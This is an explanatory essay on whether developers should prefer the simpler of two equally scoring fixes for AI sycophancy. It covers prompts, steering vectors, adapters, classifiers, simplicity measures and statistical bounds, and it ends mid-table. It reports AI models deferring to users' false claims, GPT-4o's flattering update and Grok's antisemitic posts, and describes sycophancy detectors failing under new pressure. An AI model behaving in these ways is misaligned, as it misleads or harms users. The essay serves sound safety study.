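# Should the simpler fix be preferred when two AI safety interventions perform equally well?

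## The choice between two fixes with the same score

A safety intervention, or fix, is a change that developers make to an AI model, its training or the software around it to alter how the model behaves. Developers constantly make such changes, for example when a model invents references or refuses harmless requests. They can rarely start again, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They can usually correct a problem in several ways, from adding one sentence to the model's instructions to building a pipeline of retraining, filters and rewriting. Sometimes a test shows that one fix works better, but sometimes two fixes get the same score. It is not obvious that developers should then choose the simpler fix, as scientists do with two theories that fit the data equally well.

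In an invented case, a company runs an assistant that backs down too easily. A user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the assistant disagrees, the user repeats the claim, and the assistant apologizes and agrees. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) calls this factual sycophancy, which means deferring to a user's false belief on a point the model would otherwise get right. In a test of 1,000 conversations in which users press false claims, this assistant gives in 300 times (30%).

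Two engineers each propose a fix. Fix A is a 40-token instruction placed before every conversation (a token is a word or part of one). Fix B has three components, each of which can fail or change separately: a small trained addition to the model, called an adapter; a classifier that checks each draft reply for signs of giving in; and a step that rewrites the replies the classifier flags. With either fix, the assistant gives in during 40 of the same 1,000 conversations, or 4%.

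Fixes A and B each fail in forty of a thousand conversations, so they are tied. They would still be tied at 4.0% against 4.5%, because forty failures in a thousand carry a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. The fixes can still differ, though, because A and B might fail in entirely different conversations.

B is more complicated so that its parts can back each other up. The classifier may still catch a reply that gets past the adapter. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers using this strategy, known as defence-in-depth, to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails.

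### Where a developer can intervene

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. Most of it consists of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which the program combines with the incoming text to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the weights. First, an algorithm adjusts them using a vast body of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The next stage is post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company post-trains ChatGPT by fine-tuning the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely.

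A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during use, while the prompt and the activations vary. The prompt is the text the model receives. It includes the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from the prompt to produce the next token.

A system-prompt instruction changes only the model's input and relies on its existing ability to follow instructions. Shapira and colleagues tested a thirty-word instruction, close to fix A in length, that tells the model to avoid being overly agreeable, consider whether a user's claim is correct, and gently point out what seems wrong. Instructions can also be tailored to a particular model. *Beacon* (2025), a study of sycophancy in single replies, sorts a model's failures into types and then writes an instruction against the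 most common ones.

A steering vector changes a model's activations. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, build theirs from the model's own mistakes. If the model has answered that the capital of France is London, they run it on the question once with "Paris" attached and once with "London" attached, and record the activations at a chosen layer (a model computes in layers, one after another). They subtract the wrong-answer activations from the right-answer ones and average the results over many questions to get the vector *v*. When the model is in use, the software replaces each activation *a* at that layer with *a* + λ*v*, where the number λ sets the strength of the steering. For a model with seven billion weights, the vector takes up less than 10 kilobytes.

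A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a trained correction added to the model's original weights, which stay frozen. The correction is restricted to a form that takes little storage. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an unrestricted correction would have about 16.8 million entries. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, builds the correction by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, so it needs only 8,192 numbers. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction and can change every weight in response to new examples or rewards.

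An external classifier or filter is a separate program that leaves the model unchanged. It checks the model's inputs or outputs and allows each one through, blocks it or sends it on for repair.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare methods that act on the model or its input to ways of changing a rolling ball's path. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the ball's starting point, and steering deflects the ball as it rolls. They rate prompting and steering as easy to undo and full fine-tuning as hard, and they warn that prompting is sensitive to small differences in wording. A developer can also combine methods, as in fix B.

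### What a score of 4% leaves open

The 1,000 conversations matter to the company only as evidence of how each fix will perform in future ones. That performance can be judged in three respects, and a fix can do well in one and badly in another.

A fix that does well on a test may or may not succeed on new conversations of the same kind. Suppose the engineer behind fix A rewrote the instruction a dozen times, each time keeping the version that scored best on the same 1,000 conversations. Some of its success would then be luck with that sample, and it would probably score worse on 1,000 new conversations.

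The assistant may also face conversations unlike those in the test. Researchers call a difference between test conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift, and they call a fix robust if it keeps working despite such a shift or under deliberate pressure. For sycophancy, the difference can be large. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials in which users pressed false medical claims on five models. The models gave in 2.5% of the time when the claim came with the opening question and 7.0% when it came as a challenge to an answer already given. Fabricated evidence made them more likely to give in when it came with the opening question but, oddly, less likely when it came with the later challenge. Susceptibility varied more between questions than between models. A rate of 4% therefore reflects a particular mix of questions and styles of pressure,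 and the assistant's users may bring a different mix.

Finally, a fix may have side effects, changing behavior it was not meant to alter. The test in the running example could not reveal the most worrying one. The user is wrong in every test conversation, so an assistant that never changed its answer would score a perfect 0%. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B to hold its ground under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, it abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also became 49 to 54 points worse at correcting wrong answers when shown sound evidence, depending on whether the evidence came as a reference note or as the user's own claim. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in two unmodified commercial models. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions less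 often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also changed its answer less often for a credible source (27% against 98%).

Shapira and colleagues also used all three kinds of test on Llama-3.1-8B to compare the thirty-word instruction with a more forceful one of about sixty words, a steering vector, and a method that sets 1,000 of the model's billions of weights to zero. In the table, "familiar pressure" means new questions in which the user's claim has the same wording as when the researchers chose those 1,000 weights. "User argues the point" means that the user gives a reason for the false claim. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, without user pressure.

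| Fix | Gives in: familiar pressure | Gives in: user argues the point | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
| Thirty-word instruction | 21.8% | 79.2% | 35.9% |
| Sixty-word instruction | 43.2% | 89.5% | 54.6% |
| Steering vector | 55.0% | 85.3% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 weights set to zero | 37.5% | 55.4% | 57.7% |

When a user argues, the thirty-word instruction reduces sycophancy much less than zeroing the weights does, and it lowers the score on the exam questions by 21 points. A developer who looked only at the first column would miss both differences and choose the instruction. Its effects also vary by exam and model. It did no harm on a harder version of the same exam, and on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it barely reduced sycophancy under familiar pressure, from 51.3% to 48.3%.

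Detectors like the one fix B relies on can fail in their own way. The same researchers trained one to recognize sycophantic answers from the model's activations. It was about 99% accurate on familiar kinds of pressure, but only about 51% accurate, roughly chance, when the user pushed back after the model had answered. Even then, it tended to score sycophantic answers higher than honest ones, but the cut-off between them was in the wrong place.

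Outside sycophancy, too, two methods can score almost the same on one test and very differently on another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of getting a model to bring a chosen concept into its replies. On a scale from 0 to 2, a LoRA adapter raised the concept score by 1.08 on English prompts, and a steering method called FLAS raised it by 1.06. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the adapter raised the score by 1.12 and FLAS raised it by 0.47.

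### Evidence or benefit

"Prefer the simpler fix" can mean two quite different things.

Preferring the simpler fix can be a claim about evidence. A is a short instruction and B is a three-part pipeline, and on this view that difference is a reason to expect A to do better than B in untested conversations. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) frames the old philosophical question as whether there is a rational ground for thinking that a preference for simplicity helps to minimize error. If there is, simplicity should raise a developer's confidence in A even if no one ever reads the instruction or needs to remove it.

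Preferring the simpler fix can also be a claim about its practical benefits. Anyone can read fix A in a few seconds, and deleting it restores the old assistant. Fix B needs training data, uses extra computation for every reply, and requires whoever maintains it to understand three parts and how they interact. Fix A's advantages would be worth having even if simplicity didn't help predict future failures.

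People easily confuse simplicity as evidence of safety with simplicity as a benefit in itself, as when they say "it's simpler, so it's safer". The distinction matters most when the two fixes perform almost equally well. Suppose further testing suggested that B fails slightly less often than A, the simpler fix. If simplicity is evidence, a developer might reasonably attribute B's small lead to chance. If simplicity is only a benefit, it gives the developer no reason to doubt the lead, and they have to decide how many extra failures to accept for a fix that is cheaper and easier to understand. They might accept perhaps quite a few in an assistant that recommends films, but hardly any in one that answers questions about drug doses.

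The claim that simplicity is evidence of a better fix also has to be assessed separately in each of the three respects. Simplicity might predict fewer side effects without predicting what happens when users start to argue. The claim also needs a measure of simplicity, since a fix that can be written in a few words may still change the model's replies a great deal.

### Choosing before the evidence is in

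Running more tests is a better way to break a tie than any argument from simplicity, but developers often don't have time. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update had generally done well in standard evaluations and trial users had liked it, but OpenAI says none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two prompts, which shows that the earlier one told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". The two fixes were not tied, because OpenAI said the new prompt reduced much of the harm but did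 not say it worked as well as the full rollback. But the company had to act within days, while millions of people were using the product, and it had no established test for comparing its options.

Even without an emergency, telling two good fixes apart takes a lot of testing. Distinguishing a true failure rate of 4% from one of 3% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 5,300 conversations per fix, if each fix gets its own sample, and that covers only familiar kinds of conversation. Ping and colleagues needed 240,000 trials per model to cover four kinds of user, three levels of evidence, two points in the conversation, and prompts with and without a verified answer. Those trials were all within medicine, and a licensed physician had to check the false claims. Checking for side effects multiplies the work again. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tracked 67 behaviors in *Forecasting Side Effects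 of Activation Steering* and found that steering one commonly shifts others.

The company also cannot simply adopt whatever has worked elsewhere. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of 500 simulated conversations meant to elicit sycophancy, reports that no fix applied during training is established yet and that even carefully filtered training data can produce the behavior. The company will probably have to choose between fixes A and B before it has tested most of what it would like to know about them.

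## What makes one fix simpler than another

Almost anyone would call fix A simpler than fix B, but other pairs are harder to judge. A steering vector takes many more bits to store than an instruction, but it usually takes less computation to run. Full fine-tuning changes billions of weights, but the result is still a single model that runs exactly as fast as before. People who call a fix simple may be referring to any of six quantities.

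### Six measures

Fix A has one component and fix B has three, where a component is a part that can fail or change separately. A component can itself contain many pieces. A LoRA adapter typically makes small corrections to seven weight tables in every layer, which comes to 560 corrections in an 80-layer model, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Training sets all 560 together, and a developer switches them on or off together, so they make up one component.

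The number of parameters changed is the number of weights that a fix alters or adds. For an adapter of rank *r* on a table of weights with *d*<sub>in</sub> columns and *d*<sub>out</sub> rows, this number is *r*(*d*<sub>in</sub> + *d*<sub>out</sub>). A rank-1 adapter spread over the whole of Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026).

This count depends on how the changes are stored. A developer can merge an adapter into the model by adding its correction to the original weights. The 8,192 numbers of a rank-1 adapter can then change all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 table. The number format also affects the count. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) examined earlier reports that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. In their own runs, the cause was a 16-bit format too coarse to register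 small changes. When they repeated the training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer confined to a few weights.

Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify a fix to someone who already has the base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use it to put prompts, training examples and adapters on one scale. They treat each adaptation as a computer program *P* that can read the model's weights θ. The complexity of a task *T* at score δ is then the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

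C(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*<sub>θ</sub>) ≥ δ }

No algorithm can compute this minimum in general. A working program of 1,000 bits shows only that the minimum is at most 1,000, so there may always be a shorter fix than A that also reaches 4%. In the experiments, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school math problems unaided, and a program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Prompts tended to work best among the shortest programs, small sets of training examples in the middle range, and adapters among the longest.

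KL divergence measures how far a fix moves the probabilities of the model's replies. If the base model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* with probability π₀(*y*|*x*), and the fixed model gives it with probability π(*y*|*x*), the "forward" version is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> π₀(*y*|*x*) ln [π₀(*y*|*x*) / π(*y*|*x*)]

averaged over a chosen set of prompts. It is zero if the fix changes nothing. In the running example, one can sort the assistant's replies into those that give in (30% before the fix, 4% after) and those that don't. The divergence between these two splits is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.04) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.96), or about 0.38 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Finer distinctions between replies can only add to this figure. If the measured rates are the true ones, then, fixes A and B both have a KL divergence of at least 0.38 nats on the test conversations. A fix that did little except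 make the assistant give in less often could stay close to that minimum, while one that also made it curt would go above it.

Swapping π₀ and π gives the "reverse" version, which has a minimum of 0.22 nats here. The choice between them matters for filters. If fix B's classifier completely blocks a reply that the base model occasionally gave, the forward divergence is infinite, however rare that reply was, while the reverse divergence stays finite.

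The choice of prompts also matters, because two interventions can have equal KL on neutral text and still disrupt a particular task to different degrees. Shenfeld and colleagues measure forward KL on prompts from the task they are training the model on. They find that it predicts how much the model forgets, although the correlation in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) was a moderate 0.52. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses neutral sentences instead.

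A developer also cannot infer the KL divergence from the size of a fix. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that steering vectors of equal magnitude can shift a model's output by very different amounts. Their method applies the vector just before the model scores each possible next token. A vector that raises every score equally has no effect, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so small shifts add up in long replies.

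Inference overhead is the extra computation a fix adds each time someone uses the model. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so an assistant with eight billion weights needs about 640 billion operations to process a 40-token instruction, unless its software has stored the result from an earlier conversation. A fixed steering vector needs only 4,096 additions per token, but some kinds of steering need much more computation. Entesari and colleagues compute new vectors for every prompt, which requires generating and scoring many trial replies before choosing one.

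A finished fix may not show how many steps and choices went into making it, so they are easy to overlook. Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on grade-school math from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each training run went through 7,500 problems three times and sampled four solutions per problem on each pass, or 90,000 solutions in all. For every adapter size, the researchers tried seven learning rates, averaged the results over three random seeds and kept the best rate. They also ran separate experiments to decide how to allocate so few parameters. The result depended on the training method too, since 13 numbers trained to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%. The 26-byte figure includes none of this work, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise count only the final program, not the procedure that produced it.

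Steps and choices have no standard unit, but a developer can at least record how many versions of a fix its engineers compared on the test. If the engineer behind fix A tried a dozen wordings, the count is twelve, even though the company sees only one.

### The measures disagree

The table applies four of the measures to an assistant with eight billion weights of 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). Some details of Fix B are invented for this example. Its adapter has three million parameters, the minimum that Morris and colleagues give for an ordinary LoRA on Llama3-8B. Its classifier is a separate model with 100 million weights, and its rewriting step is a 60-token instruction to the assistant.

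| Fix | Components | Numbers changed or added | Description length | Extra computation in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-token instruction (fix A) | 1 | 0 | 680 bits | 40 more tokens to read per conversation |
| Steering vector | 1 | 4,096 | 65,536 bits | 4,096 additions per token |
| Rank-1 adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 table | 1 | 8,192 | about 131,000 bits | About 16,000 operations per token, or none if merged |
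| Adapter, classifier and rewriting step (fix B) | 3 | 103 million | about 1.6 billion bits | Classifier reads every draft; assistant rewrites flagged ones |
| Full fine-tune | 1 | 8 billion | 128 billion bits | None |

The instruction is the simplest fix by description length, and the full fine-tune is the most complex, with a description nearly 190 million times longer. The full fine-tune is the simplest by extra computation, because it only replaces old weights with new ones. It ties with the instruction on number of components, while fix B has the most, although B's description is almost 80 times shorter than the fine-tune's.

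Fix A is simpler than fix B in every column, so the running example is an easy one. A developer choosing between an instruction and a steering vector, or between fix B and a full fine-tune, would have to decide which column matters. The table leaves out KL divergence and steps and choices because neither follows from a fix's specification. The developer has to measure the KL divergence on real prompts and keep a record of the choices.

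### Short in one notation, long in another

Even the bit counts in the table depend on how the fix is encoded. The figure of 680 bits comes from giving every token the same number of bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a more efficient code based on the model's predictions, in which a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits, so forty of them take 160. Forty tokens picked at random would take more than 680 bits on average.

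The description of a full fine-tune can be made much shorter if a developer provides the training data and a script that repeats the training instead of listing the new weights. The smallest model in the same experiments has about three billion weights, which take about 48 billion bits to write out. One fine-tuning dataset takes about 30 million bits, or 1,600 times less. Conversely, the correction that Morris and colleagues trained would take about five million numbers if written as an ordinary rank-2 LoRA. They needed to train only 13 because their software combines those numbers with fixed random matrices and with patterns already in the model's weights.

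*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* points out that for any hypothesis with a short description in one language, someone can design another language in which its description is long. The usual reply is that if two programming languages are both fully general, the complexities they assign to a task differ by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove this theorem for their own measure.

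The constant hardly matters when one fix takes 680 bits and the other 128 billion, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two short instructions. In the experiments, the scripts that load and run the adaptations take between about 2,000 and 8,400 bits, several times the length of fix A. Those figures leave out the Python libraries that the scripts use, which the researchers count as part of the language. As they acknowledge, someone could abuse this rule by putting a whole fix into a library, and all of fix B would then take one line of code.

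Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam’s razor* gives the standard example, the family of curves sin(α*x*), which has a single adjustable number, α. Such a curve can label points on a line, with "yes" where the curve is above zero and "no" where it is below. For points at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, setting α to 101π gives yes, no, yes, and setting it to 1,011π gives no, yes, no. Other values produce the other six combinations. With any number of points spaced in this way, adjusting α is enough to fit every possible set of labels perfectly, even labels chosen by coin flips. The family's VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, is therefore infinite.

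The trick stores the labels in the digits of α, so fitting a thousand points can take a number about a thousand digits long. Those digits add to the description length but not to the parameter count. If a computer stores α in 16 bits, α can take at most 65,536 values, and the family's capacity to fit data becomes finite. Capacity is also a property of the whole family of curves a person could have chosen, not of the one they end up with, and it doesn't depend on the notation they use.

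### Parsimony and elegance

Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of simplicity in theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* explains: elegance, which means having few and concise basic principles, and parsimony, which means assuming few kinds of things. Improving one often worsens the other. For example, astronomers could explain irregularities in the orbits of known planets by assuming a planet nobody had yet observed, Neptune, which added an object to the solar system but kept the laws of motion as they were.

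A fix is elegant, roughly, if its description is short, and parsimonious if it has few components. Suppose fix A fails whenever users cite studies that don't exist. Its engineer could add a page of special cases to the instruction, or keep the instruction as it is and add a ten-line script that looks up each cited study in a public index. The longer instruction is more parsimonious because it is still one component. The original instruction plus the script is more elegant because together they take up less than a page.

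One theory is clearly more parsimonious than another when the other makes all the same assumptions and more. If fix B consisted of fix A's instruction plus a classifier, A would be more parsimonious however the parts were counted. But B does not include A's instruction, so the comparison depends on how one groups the parts. An engineer might reasonably count B's classifier and rewriting step as a single "output guard", giving B two components. Requiring that components can fail separately rules out some groupings but still leaves room for choice. The classifier's weights may be sound while its cut-off is wrong, so someone could count those as two components.

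### A few lines that changed Grok

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The same measures of simplicity apply to these changes, though they were not safety fixes, and the episode is a hard case for any measure based on a fix's size.

Over the weekend of July 5 and 6, xAI added lines to Grok's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that one line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views as long as they were substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a software update unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions.

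On July 8, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", posted antisemitic stereotypes, and named Adolf Hitler when a user asked which historical figure would best deal with Jewish people. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes these posts and adds that Turkey blocked some access to Grok and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. xAI disabled the chatbot after an update had been live for 16 hours.

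Early news reports linked the posts to the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI removed the same day. The company later gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. After testing the instructions with parts removed, xAI blamed three of the outdated lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

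The worst posts came within a day of the update, which fits xAI's account. But outsiders cannot easily check that account. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the system prompt history xAI had published. The weekend's additions may also have contributed.

On either account, the change was tiny. The three lines that xAI blamed contain 55 words, or very roughly 1,100 bits at 17 bits a token. They changed no weights and added almost no computation. They were about as simple as fix A by component count, parameters changed, description length and inference overhead.

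KL divergence could have measured how much the lines changed Grok's behavior, but only on the right prompts. If the lines mainly amplified what was already in a thread, a test on posts about football might have shown almost no change. Fix A's 40 tokens might likewise have little effect in one kind of conversation and a large effect in another.

Another short edit had a large effect on Grok in May 2025, when an xAI employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt without approval and Grok repeated the idea in public, according to The Decoder. xAI's edits also moved Grok in more than one direction. Musk had complained that the chatbot was too "woke", and by July 11, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions The New York Times took from an ideology survey, but to the left on about a third, as FlowingData (2025) reported.

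xAI's next repairs were short as well. Grok had been searching the web when users asked for its surname and finding the "MechaHitler" meme, and when users asked for its opinion it had been looking up what Musk thought. On July 15, Willison (2025) described the company's remedy as a few changes to the prompt, the most relevant of which told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

### Matching the measure to the argument

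The right measure of simplicity depends on the reason for preferring the simpler fix. If the reason is that a simple fix will also succeed on new conversations of the same kind, the relevant measures are description length and a count of the alternatives tried, because they reflect how many fixes the developer could have picked and how many they tested. A parameter count can fail to reflect this at all, as the sine curves show. If the reason is that a simple fix has fewer side effects, the relevant measure is KL divergence on a stated set of prompts. The number of components is relevant if the concern is that complicated systems break more easily, and inference overhead measures one part of running costs.

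The number of parameters changed and the description length both matter to the claim that small fixes are easier to audit, because they determine how much there is to inspect. But the lines that xAI blamed take only a few seconds to read, and the company still had to run experiments to find out which ones had caused the trouble.

The claim that simple fixes keep working in unfamiliar situations is the hardest to match with a measure of simplicity. Description length seems the natural measure, since a 680-bit fix can store little about the peculiarities of a test. But if the fix is an instruction, its 680 bits don't include the billions of weights that it needs in order to work.

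## Occam's razor and new cases of the same kind

Fix A's simplicity can help the company predict how A and B will do in new conversations only if the test leaves their failure rates uncertain and simplicity is evidence about those rates.

### How much the tie shows

Suppose the company had drawn a separate random sample of 1,000 conversations for each fix. A failure rate *p* measured on *n* conversations has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.62 percentage points at 4%. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is √2 times as large, or 0.88 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the company would know the difference between A and B only to within about 1.7 points. The true failure rate could be 3.5% for fix A and 5% for fix B. If users press false claims in a million conversations a month, fix B would then fail 15,000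 more times a month than fix A.

The company tried both fixes on the same conversations, so the uncertainty depends on how much their failures overlap. If both fixes failed in the same 30 conversations and each also failed in 10 others, only those 20 others help show which fix is better, and the interval shrinks to about ±0.9 points. If they never failed in the same conversation, it stays at about ±1.75 points. The company already has the data to check this.

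A perfect score would also leave some doubt. A fix with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of producing no failures in 1,000 conversations, since 0.997<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.05. A developer who sees no failures in that many conversations can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%.

Developers often report "no significant difference" between two fixes, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the fixes are equally good. Suppose one fix fails in 2 of 50 conversations and another in 5 of 50. The difference is not significant, but its confidence interval runs from about 4 points in favor of the second fix to 16 points in favor of the first. Almost any two fixes will show no significant difference if the test is small enough. To show that two fixes are equivalent, a developer has to decide beforehand how large a difference would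 matter, then test enough conversations that the whole interval lies inside that margin. For a margin of one point, this takes about 2,950 conversations per fix, even if the two scores are identical. For half a point, it takes about 11,800.

### Domingos's two razors

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two principles that people in machine learning had been calling Occam's razor. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, discusses both. According to the first, one should choose the simpler of two models with the same true error rate because simplicity is "desirable in itself". According to the second, one should choose the simpler of two models with the same error rate on the data used to build them because it will probably make fewer errors on new data. Domingos accepted the first and rejected the second.

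The two razors correspond to the two meanings of "prefer the simpler fix", but each has a condition that the tie between A and B doesn't quite meet. The company can't be sure the first razor applies, because nobody knows the fixes' true failure rates. The second applies only to the extent that the engineers used the 1,000 conversations to build or choose their fixes.

Domingos's main theoretical objection to the second razor came from the "no free lunch" theorems. Ten unseen yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 different sets of answers. If every set is equally likely, any method, simple or complicated, predicts five answers correctly on average. For every domain where simpler models predict better, there is another possible domain where they predict worse.

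Sterkenburg agrees that this rules out any justification of simplicity that holds in every possible world. But developers aren't equally likely to face every possible world. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, point out that neural networks have a built-in bias toward simple functions. Averaged over all possible rules from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output, the networks do no better than chance. They do well in practice because the data people care about is highly structured, and nobody has fully explained where that structure comes from. On this view, whether a preference for simplicity works depends partly on the domain.

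Experiments on decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about it, have had mixed results. Webb developed a procedure that adds questions to a finished tree. In experiments published in 1996, the larger trees classified the training data exactly as the originals did but were more accurate on new data on average. Esmeir and Markovitch, in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, sampled many trees that all fitted the same training data and reported convincing evidence that the smaller ones tend to predict better. These results may be compatible, since smaller trees can be better in general even if a particular way of enlarging them helps. A developer can learn little from either result about prompts and adapters, which rely on a huge, already trained model.

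### From bits to a guarantee

The best-known theoretical argument for the second razor is a counting argument that Anselm Blumer and three colleagues published in 1987 as "Occam's Razor". Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that the 1987 version assumed error-free data and a rule that fits every case. The more general version below allows for failures.

The argument assumes that the conversations an engineer uses to develop a fix are independent random draws from the same source as future conversations. If users later press their claims in new ways, the guarantee no longer holds.

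It also assumes a code that represents every possible fix as a string of bits and is chosen before anyone looks at the conversations. There are only 2<sup>*K*</sup> strings of *K* bits, so at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> fixes can have strings of that length.

Now take a single fix, chosen in advance, and try it on *m* conversations. It may get lucky. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its observed failure rate falls below its true rate by more than ε is at most *e*<sup>−2*m*ε²</sup>. The chance that at least one of the 2<sup>*K*</sup> fixes gets that lucky is no larger than the sum of their separate chances, 2<sup>*K*</sup>*e*<sup>−2*m*ε²</sup>. Setting this sum equal to a small number δ, the risk of error the developer will accept, and solving for ε gives the Occam bound:

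true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*]

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all *K*-bit fixes, so it holds for whichever one the developer chooses after seeing the results. To cover fixes of different lengths together, the developer gives each *K*-bit fix a share 2<sup>−*K*</sup> of the total risk δ. The shares add up to no more than δ as long as no fix's string is the beginning of another's.

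Suppose the engineers developed their fixes on 10,000 conversations, and the company accepts a 5% risk of error (δ = 0.05). For the 680-bit instruction, the second term of the bound, or the gap, is

√[(680 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 20,000] ≈ 0.15

If fix A failed in 4% of the development conversations, its true failure rate is therefore at most about 19%. For a steering vector of 65,536 bits, the bound on the gap between the development and true failure rates is about 1.5, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 1. For fix B, with 1.6 billion bits, the bound is more than 200.

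If A and B had tied at 4% on the development conversations, A would have a weak guarantee and B would have none. This favors A, but it doesn't imply that B will fail more often. The bound only limits how badly the development results could have misled the engineer in the worst case, which is far from the typical one, and B's true rate might still be 4% or lower. To bring the bound on fix A's gap down to one percentage point, the engineer would need about 2.4 million development conversations.

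Fix A's 680 bits can leave out the model's weights, provided that the model's developers set those weights without using the 10,000 conversations. The bound depends on how many ways the engineer could have fitted a fix to those conversations, and weights set without them don't add any. If the conversations were part of the model's training data, the guarantee fails.

### What a fresh test changes

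If neither engineer has used the 1,000 test conversations, each tests a single finished fix. Nobody uses this test to choose among 2<sup>*K*</sup> candidates, so the *K* ln 2 term disappears. The gap is then √(3.0/2,000), or about 0.039, for both fixes, regardless of Fix B's 1.6 billion bits.

With 4% observed failures, the guaranteed limit on each fix's failure rate is therefore 7.9%. An exact calculation from 40 failures in 1,000 gives a tighter limit of about 5.2%, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible failure rate and is loose for small ones. A and B get the same limit under either method, so a tie on a fresh test gives the company no statistical reason to expect the shorter fix to do better on conversations of the same kind.

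This changes if the engineers choose their fixes by their test scores. Suppose an engineer writes a dozen wordings of an instruction, each with a true failure rate of 5%. If their failures are independent, the best of the twelve will fail in about 3.9% of 1,000 test conversations by luck, and the best of 500 will fail in about 3%. The Occam bound accounts for this by replacing the 2<sup>*K*</sup> possible fixes with the number of candidates. For 500 candidates listed in advance, the gap is √[(ln 500 + ln 20)/2,000], or about 0.068.

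Five hundred candidates are equivalent to a description length of about nine bits. This holds whether each candidate is a sentence or a pipeline with a billion parameters, because the test can give misleading results only for the candidates the engineer considered.

Engineers rarely list their candidates in advance, though. They try one and use its score to write the next, so the count has to include every version they would have tried if the scores had been different. If an engineer learns after each round only whether the latest version beat the best one so far, the second version can be one of two, the third one of four, and so on. Over twelve rounds, this adds up to 4,095 possible versions. The table gives the resulting gaps on 1,000 test conversations, again with δ = 0.05.

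| What the engineer could have chosen | Possible fixes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One fix, finished before the test | 1 | 0.039 |
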